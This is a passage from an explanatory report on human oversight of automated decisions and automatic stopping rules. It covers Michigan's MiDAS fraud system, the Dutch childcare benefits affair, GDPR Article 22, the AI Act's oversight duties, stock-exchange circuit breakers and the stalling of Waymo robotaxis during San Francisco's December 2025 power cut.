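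People eventually corrected MiDAS. According to a 2021 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's director turned off the automatic findings after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. Human reviewers then reversed about 44,000 findings. In 15% of the reversals reported in May 2017, they had reached the claimant and learned something new. The reviewers had better information than the original investigators and were allowed to reach a different answer.

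### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials were involved throughout a similar failure. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters. From 2013, it used a risk model to choose applications for officials to check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model for using nationality as a risk factor and for giving officials no explanation of high scores.

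The officials then applied a strict rule: a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead them to reclaim a whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. An official might correctly confirm that a signature was missing and still ruin the family. In 2017, an agency lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised in writing that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but managers did not follow her advice. The courts upheld the strict rule until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

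The Dutch reviewers had no explanation of the score, but even a perfect one would not have been enough, because they were checking for errors under a policy that was itself the main problem.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions.

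The second paragraph allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the third paragraph, an organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The fourth restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records.

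A benefits agency would usually rely on a law that authorises its automated decisions. The legislature must then choose the safeguards. The article does not require these to include human intervention, although an explanatory recital says they should. A European government could therefore authorise a system like MiDAS, but a court could ask whether its safeguards were adequate.

The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

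A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA declined to reveal the details, arguing that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The CJEU rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding how to treat the person.

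The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the calculation, because it would not have made the decision.

The judgment does not define "strongly". The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, which made this case fairly easy. A lower rate of agreement would be harder to interpret, and even a high one is ambiguous. If a score is right 97% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 97% of the time, while a clerk who never opens the file will agree every time. Because these rates are so close, a court would also need to know what reviewers do when the score is wrong.

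If the ban applied in Michigan, it would clearly cover the fully automated findings, unless a law authorised them. The SCHUFA judgment might also cover many findings in the investigators' group, since the agency's rules determined the answer. That would extend the judgment, however, because the SCHUFA case concerned two separate organisations.

The European Commission has proposed to relax Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. AK Europa says the change would make automated decisions easier. The Council of the EU's draft *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 2026) rewrote the proposal. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

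### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead concerns the person who watches the system. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people who do it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

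- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these duties cover much of what a reviewer needs. But they don't set a minimum time per case, and they don't require a source of information other than the machine or evidence that overseers catch errors.

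A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. But a face-recognition system searches a large database for the most similar faces, so its false matches tend to be lookalikes, which may fool both reviewers. The share of false matches that both accept could then be close to 20%. The two reviewers would be more useful if one checked something other than the face, such as where the person had been that day.

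EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

The Act classes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk. MiDAS might still have escaped Article 14, because the Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. The judge in the Michigan case called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Losing a tax refund does a claimant as much harm whether a logic tree or a neural network made the decision, so the GDPR's broader phrase, "automated processing", fits the harm better.

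None of the Article 14 duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for benefits, credit and hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into products from 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, Europeans who want a human to review an automated benefit decision have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

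### Can anyone enforce awareness?

Article 14 of the AI Act is apparently the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The European Parliament warned during drafting that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, but the final recitals omit this warning.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the law places the duty on the wrong party. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation, and its causes include workload, motivation and management. A software company that designs a good warning screen still cannot stop a benefits office from giving each worker 200 cases a day.

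They also doubt that anyone could prove a breach. If a benefits officer approved a false fraud flag, a claimant who blamed automation bias would have to establish the right answer, which may be in dispute, and show that the officer would have reached it without the flag. The officer could always reply that the evidence looked convincing. And because the provider's duty is to enable awareness of the bias, a paragraph in the manual might satisfy it. Even proper training about the bias only partly helped in Skitka's flight-simulator experiments.

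Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself, rather than awareness of it. The bias is much easier to prove across many decisions than in a single one. An agency could hide the computer's flag from a random sample of officers and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it. If the officers who saw the flag approved far more false findings, the flag would be the likely cause. Regulators could ask for such a test without having to establish what any officer was thinking.

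### An experiment on discrimination

One reason to require oversight is to prevent discrimination. The study of hiring and lending that the EDPS cites, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether it does. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well.

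In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third decided alone, a third had recommendations from a "generic" AI, and a third from a "fair" AI. The generic models favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The fair models did not use gender or nationality.

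Human oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating, because the professionals followed its recommendations as readily as those of the fair AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The professionals tended to prefer their compatriots, and some overrode fair recommendations to suit their preferences, which helped preserve the nationality bias.

The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, so ignorance of the risk does not explain their choices. Money may partly explain them. Participants earned more if the people they chose did well, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately on the researchers' data, at about 91% to 92% compared with 85% for the fair ones. Participants who wanted to earn more therefore had a reason to follow the discriminatory advice. This fits the later interviews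 and workshops, in which participants put their employer's interests first.

The stakes were only a few euros, and the participants could not question an applicant or ask for references. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and a review with clear instructions might work better. But as in real oversight, the reviewer in the experiment worked for the organisation that benefits from the decision. A law that relies on the reviewer to protect the applicant needs to give the reviewer some reason to do so.

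### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a technology-policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably.

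Green thinks the rules are harmful as well as useless, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise defend. When the algorithm fails, the official who was supposed to oversee it gets the blame, instead of the people who bought it or chose how to use it.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision. If the agency proposed human oversight as a safeguard, it would also have to show evidence that the oversight works. The public and its representatives would then have to review and approve the proposal before the agency could proceed.

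Such a test can be small. If 85% of MiDAS's automated findings were unsound, a thorough investigation of 100 random findings before launch would very probably have given an estimate between 78% and 92%. But the investigators would have needed to contact claimants and obtain weekly wages. If they had applied the agency's logic trees instead, they would have upheld most of the unsound findings and certified the system as safe.

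Reviewers with independent evidence do catch algorithms' errors, as Michigan's did in 2016 and 2017, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. Green's proposal requires only that the success of human oversight varies a great deal and that an agency cannot assume it, and both points are well supported. A more practical objection to the proposal is that officials working without algorithms also make many mistakes, and nobody requires them to prove their accuracy first. An agency should therefore compare the algorithm and its overseers with the process they would replace, because a demanding test applied only to the new system could keep a worse one in place.

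### Review as a right to be heard

Other legal scholars defend human review on grounds that do not depend on how many errors it catches. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to challenge significant decisions that AI makes about them. Someone accused of fraud has an interest in learning the reasons, giving their side and having an identifiable official who is accountable for the result. These matter even if the official usually upholds the decision, just as a fair trial matters to defendants who lose. The GDPR similarly groups human intervention with the rights to express a view and to contest the decision.

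Individual challenges can also reveal a fault that affects everyone. In Michigan, claimants who appealed showed administrative law judges records that MiDAS had failed to read. In April 2014, one judge blamed a "glitch" in the new system, but the agency kept issuing automatic findings for another 16 months. Each ruling corrected one case, and nothing required the agency to look for others like it.

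Claimants resolved only about 7% of the roughly 67,700 penalised cases through appeals. In the rest, they had missed the notice, failed to understand it, accepted the finding or let the deadline pass. A right to contest a decision does little to help someone who first learns of the decision when their tax refund is taken.

The courts' record on accountability is mixed. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for due process violations. In 2023, a federal appeals court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that two agency supervisors were immune from the lawsuit by the four remaining claimants. The agency had sent those claimants notices and offered several levels of appeal before it took any money, and no earlier case clearly established that such procedures were unlawful.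 The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate. Still, the ruling supports part of Green's concern, because a review procedure that did little for most of the accused helped protect the officials who ran the system.

The defence is a persuasive argument for hearings, but an agency should not be able to cite a hearing as evidence that its decisions are accurate. The defence also implies more specific duties than "human review". The agency would have to state the facts behind an accusation, make sure that the notice arrived, and wait for a hearing before taking money. It could not treat silence as a confession. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Labor now includes some of these duties. Before establishing an overpayment, a state must try to verify weekly earnings with the employer and give the claimant a chance to respond.

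Michigan also had no rule linking the system's use to the results of appeals. If the agency had committed to suspending automatic findings once judges had overturned a certain share of them, the decision to stop would not have depended on a director who said she was unaware of any problems with the system.

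## Trading halts on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have automatic stopping rules, which Michigan's unemployment agency lacked. Trading stops if prices move far enough, whether or not anyone in charge has noticed a problem. In March 2020, more than 28% of the shares listed on the two main American exchanges had at least one such pause, up from 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

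American exchanges introduced their first "circuit breakers", or planned trading halts, in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 22.6% in one day. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at their regulator's request, describes this history. A presidential task force had pointed out that chaos and system failure had partly stopped trading in 1987 anyway, and that planned halts would be better. In a crash, sellers can run out of buyers for a few minutes, and prices then reflect that shortage more than what the companies are worth, so a halt gives buyers time to arrive.

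### How the halts work

| Type of halt | Trigger | Length | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide | The S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes | All US shares and share options |
| Market-wide | The S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | Rest of the day | All US shares and share options |
| Price band | A share's price gets stuck at the edge of a band around its recent average | 5 minutes | That share |
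| Stop logic | Pending orders would push a futures price too far | 5 seconds in 2010 | That futures contract |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. Price bands replaced a simpler rule from 2010 that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The bands also block trades at prices outside them, so they can prevent some bad trades without a halt.

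The Chicago futures exchange CME uses stop logic to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price has fallen to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. When the software detects that such a chain would carry the price beyond a set range, it puts the contract into a "reserve" state, in which traders can enter, change or cancel orders but no trades go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011).

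All these rules respond to prices, and a price cannot show whether a fall comes from a faulty program or from terrible news.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The most famous of these pauses took place during the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their findings that September, in the second report listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

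Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As other traders bought and resold contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

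*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) tracks the price of the E-mini to the millisecond. The price fell nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, starting at about 2:42. At 2:45:28 the stop logic paused trading for five seconds. The price began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed, and by 2:55 it had returned to its level before the fall.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell about 9% and the lowest threshold was then 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, since the rule allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

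Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then was back at $39.51 by 2:50. CME Group, which had an interest in defending its own pause, pointed out that when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some shares, orders went to other venues, where prices kept dropping. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

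The rebound closely followed the five-second pause, but this does not prove that the pause ended the crash, although the regulators' staff thought it had helped. Stop logic operates only when a fall is already extreme, and extreme falls caused by a shortage of buyers tend to reverse. Some rebounds would therefore follow a pause even if it had no effect.

Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation for the recovery in the data feeds. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 started to arrive late, so traders saw increasingly stale prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late. The recovery started immediately afterwards, which was also shortly after the futures pause. The pause may have caused the recovery, it may have been necessary but not sufficient, or it may simply have coincided with the labelling.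 Aldrich and colleagues call their observation "preliminary and tenuous", and one crash isn't enough to show which explanation is right. A better test would compare many pauses with price falls that almost triggered one.

If the pause did work, it probably worked by giving trading software time to respond. Hardly anyone can reconsider an investment in five seconds, but a program can cancel a sale or enter a bid. The recovery was incomplete. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting near the current price stayed much lower than before the crash.

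The cause of the fall is also disputed. The US government later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues think this is highly unlikely, because such orders had little or no effect on later prices in their data. Some people also blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. But Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The flash crash* (2017) that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

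### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

An exchange's trading halt protects the market from large price moves, but it may not protect a firm from ruinous losses caused by its own errors. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of faulty software (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a software switch, or flag, that had once activated a program called Power Peg. On the eighth server, the flag still started Power Peg. That program was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold what the customer wanted, but Knight had moved the function that kept count elsewhere in 2005 and had not retested the program. It therefore kept sending orders, and while processing 212 customer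 orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on these warnings. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, sounded no alarm when the account exceeded it and could not block orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight acquired unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect in about a second.

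Knight instead relied on its technology team to find the fault while the system kept trading. The team guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The staff had the authority to act, but their diagnosis was wrong and they had no written guidance on when to disconnect from the market, which they could have done without diagnosing the fault.

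The exchanges' rules were poorly suited to this failure. A trigger based on a 10% price move within five minutes can miss a program that spreads its trades over 154 stocks and most of an hour. Brokers were already legally required to control such risks, and Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under that requirement.

### August 2015: an out-of-date trigger and repeated halts

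On 24 August 2015, one type of trading halt operated more than a thousand times, but the market-wide halt, which required a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index, did not operate. The SEC staff's research note on that morning, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, attributes this to old prices in the index. The NYSE partly relied on people to open trading on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. The official index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so it showed a maximum fall of 5.2%, while a large fund holding the same shares fell 7.8%.

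On August 24, the price bands halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that investors can buy and sell like shares. Such a fund normally trades close to the value of its holdings, because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper, the fund's shares or the holdings, and sell the other. They can't do this safely when they don't know what the fund's shares are worth, or when a halt might leave them stuck halfway through the trade. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that day.

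Prices had to plunge before the bands took effect, so the halts cannot have started the trouble. Late openings on the NYSE do not fully explain it either, because a fund tracking Nasdaq-listed companies was extremely volatile even though all of those companies had opened on time. But repeated halts probably made it harder for traders to bring prices back into line. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt at all, but the rest were halted more than three times each on average, which suggests that trading often resumed before enough buyers had returned.

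The company that calculates the S&P 500 later switched to prices from all exchanges. When the market opened sharply lower on 16 March 2020, the index crossed the 7% threshold after one second.

### China and the magnet effect

China's regulators announced a circuit breaker in September 2015, after Shanghai's main index had fallen more than 40% over the summer. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day. The rule took effect on 1 January 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. After trading resumed, the index's loss reached 7%, closing the market for the day. DW's *China shares trade suspended* (2016) reported that the same thing happened on 7 January, when the exchanges were open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

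Critics blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so bring it about. Suppose that a shareholder wants to sell today. Selling immediately costs c compared with waiting for a better price, and being trapped by a halt costs L. If the chance of a halt is p, it is better to sell immediately when

pL > c

or equivalently

p > c/L

Suppose, for illustration, that selling immediately costs a shareholder 0.5% and being trapped overnight by a market closure costs 3%. The shareholder should sell once the chance of a closure exceeds about 17%. If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and being trapped costs 0.6%, the shareholder should wait unless the chance of a halt exceeds about 83%. Each sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely and gives other shareholders a reason to sell.

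By this reasoning, the dangerous part of China's rule was the closure at 7%, particularly because the index was only two percentage points from that threshold when trading resumed after the first halt. American exchanges had made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997, the Dow fell 350 points (4.54%), which stopped trading for half an hour. It fell another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, and the second halt closed the market for the day. Observers later concluded that the low, closely spaced thresholds and the prospect of closure might have added to the selling.

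Neither episode proves a magnet effect, because sellers had other reasons to sell. In a statement quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*, China's regulator said that the circuit breaker was "not the main reason for the market slump", but that its negative effects outweighed the positive ones. SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* also noted that several other factors had put Chinese shares under pressure for weeks. The regulator's decision to suspend the rule was still sensible, because a market open for 15 minutes was of little use, whether or not there was a magnet effect.

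### The halts of March 2020

The American market-wide halt had not operated since 1997 when the pandemic set it off four times in ten days.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

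The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the index has not approached under the current rules. It argued that prices kept falling after each 7% halt and then reversed before reaching 13%, so neither threshold seemed to attract them. The index also fell 6.1% on 11 March and recovered without reaching 7%.

Price movements after the 7% halts are weak evidence about a magnet effect, which would show up as faster selling before a halt. On three of the four days, the halt came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy selling of futures overnight, so traders had hardly any time to rush to sell before it. On 18 March, the index took more than two hours to fall to the threshold, and the Working Group described the decline as gradual. This is some evidence against a magnet effect, but it comes from only one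 day.

The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, studied the same halts using detailed trading records and reported in 2022 that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before trading stopped. This is more direct evidence, although exchanges have an interest in defending their safeguards. Another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening. Trading volume also rose, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, so a halt may bring buyers back even if prices remain volatile for the next few minutes.

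The American results don't show that China's design was sound. The first halt lasted 15 minutes in both countries, but when American trading resumed at −7%, the market was still 13 percentage points away from closing for the day. Researchers will struggle to measure the effect precisely in the United States, because the S&P 500 has fallen 7% below the previous close on only 16 days since 1962.

### Choosing the trigger, length, scope and restart

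American exchanges have repeatedly changed their thresholds in response to the latest crash. The first halt required a fall of about 12% in 1988, 5.4% in early 1997, 10% in 1998 and 7% from 2012. If the threshold is too low, trading stops on ordinary bad days, and if it is too high, trading continues through events like the Flash Crash. Halts could also be based on the price of a fund or future instead of the index. A fund or future trades constantly, so its price is rarely as stale as the index was in 2015, but one burst of orders can distort it. In December 2020, the price of the largest S&P 500 fund jumped by more than 3% and fell back in less than a second. The Working Group preferred to keep using the index, which seems right because the index now draws on prices from all exchanges.

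The length of a trading halt should depend on who needs the time. Five seconds may be enough for programs to replace missing orders, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports an advisory committee's warning that it could be too short after a big news event. People need minutes to read the news and phone clients. The original halts lasted one or two hours, and exchanges shortened them as technology let brokers process orders faster. A stopped market is less hazardous than a driverless car stopped in traffic, but shareholders cannot sell during a halt and still bear the risk of a further fall.

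A halt should also cover every market where the same thing or close substitutes trade. In March 2020, trading in all of the more than 9,000 US-listed shares and funds stopped on time, but CME had to stop futures trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began.

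A trading halt can produce new information, unlike the 30-second wait imposed in the experiment with photographs of meals. Traders submit orders during the halt, and the exchange then holds an auction to set a single price at which the most shares can trade. If buy and sell orders are too unbalanced, some exchanges extend the auction instead of reopening at an extreme price. In March 2020, exchange-traded products with this protection were less likely to be halted again within half an hour than those without it.

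Under a change made in October 2020, CME reopens its stock-index futures five minutes before share trading resumes after a halt, so that investors can see a futures price first. The March 2020 halts came before this change, so their calm reopenings are not evidence that it works.

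## Robotaxis that stop and ask

A driverless taxi that stops at a junction blocks the vehicles behind it, possibly including an ambulance. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that companies generally program the cars to stop and request remote help when the software is uncertain what to do. This is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it failed in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut gave a whole fleet the same reason to request help.

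### How a car gets help

Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 3,000 driverless vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, so the assistants wait in a pool and answer requests rather than watching the cars drive.

That month, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, gave an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might need help. Waymo replied that its software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if the car could confidently proceed. A Waymo request then goes through four steps:

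1. The system assigns the request to a free assistant with the right certification for that type of question.
2. The assistant looks at live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect, as TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* describes.
3. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
4. The car's software compares the suggestion with what its sensors show, then follows, delays or rejects it.

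Remote assistants normally cannot steer or brake. Tesla's assistants can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but told Senator Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

Waymo also told Markey that an answer takes seconds on average, and that the software stays in control in the meantime and resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant replies. If the connection fails, the car should find a place to pull over. An Aurora truck should leave the freeway if nobody responds. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalled writing earlier in 2025 that he did not know whether a Waymo car that still has a connection keeps moving while it waits, pulls over or just pauses in its lane.

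The car can reject bad advice, but this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist its sensors detect, but when it asks for help because it cannot interpret the scene, it has much less information to check the answer against.

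### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reports that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. on a Saturday and peaked two hours later. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go.

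Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

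Public accounts disagree about how many cars stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number at more than 1,500. But Waymo told a state regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA's figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, many of which must have stopped more than once.

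People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo said the surge in requests that had held up its cars also slowed the hotline, which was the city's means of reporting the problem. Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

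The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and a car without a connection gets no answer however many assistants are free. Smith suggests other possibilities: Waymo may have sorted the requests badly, the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or they may have blocked one another, so that a car with an answer still could not move until another did.

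Waymo could settle this by publishing when each car asked for help, when it got an answer and when it moved. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company declined to give regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing in March, Waymo would not state the ratio of assistants to cars, although it had published figures two weeks earlier from which the ratio could be estimated.

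### How a small shortfall becomes a long queue

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 40 remote workers each handle two requests a minute, for a total of 80, and a blackout produces 100 requests a minute. After half an hour, the number of cars waiting is

(100 − 80) × 30 = 600

and a new request has to wait

600 / 80 = 7.5 minutes

When 100 requests arrive each minute and the team answers only 80, a first-come, first-served queue delays every car, not just one in five. A car that asks half an hour after the backlog starts waits seven and a half minutes. If requests then fall to 40 a minute, the workers need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

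The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In a real fleet, waiting cars send fewer new requests, which slows the growth of the queue. But they also block other cars, some of which may then need help.

Ten more workers would have kept pace with the requests, but the company's staffing would have looked generous the day before. Suppose the fleet normally averages 40 requests a minute, half of what the team can handle. If cars ask for unrelated reasons, such as a delivery van on one street and a burst water main on another, the total will be between about 28 and 52 in 95% of minutes and will practically never reach 80. A blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to ask, so the requests arrive together and may far exceed what the team can handle.

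This mistake becomes easier to make as a fleet grows. Ordinary demand for remote help varies proportionally less in a larger fleet, so a company can run its remote team with less spare capacity and see no ill effects. But the spike in demand during a blackout grows with the fleet. This may be why Waymo's confirmations worked in smaller outages.

A car should also ask for help in fewer uncertain situations when the queue is long. The referral thresholds for breast scans assumed that every review imposes the same burden, but here the burden grows with the number of cars waiting.

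Waymo's main change was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue and also remove some of the doubt that led the cars to ask. On an ordinary day, a light that appears dark might be working but hard for the cameras to see, whereas during a known blackout it is very probably dark. Waymo also told the city that it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

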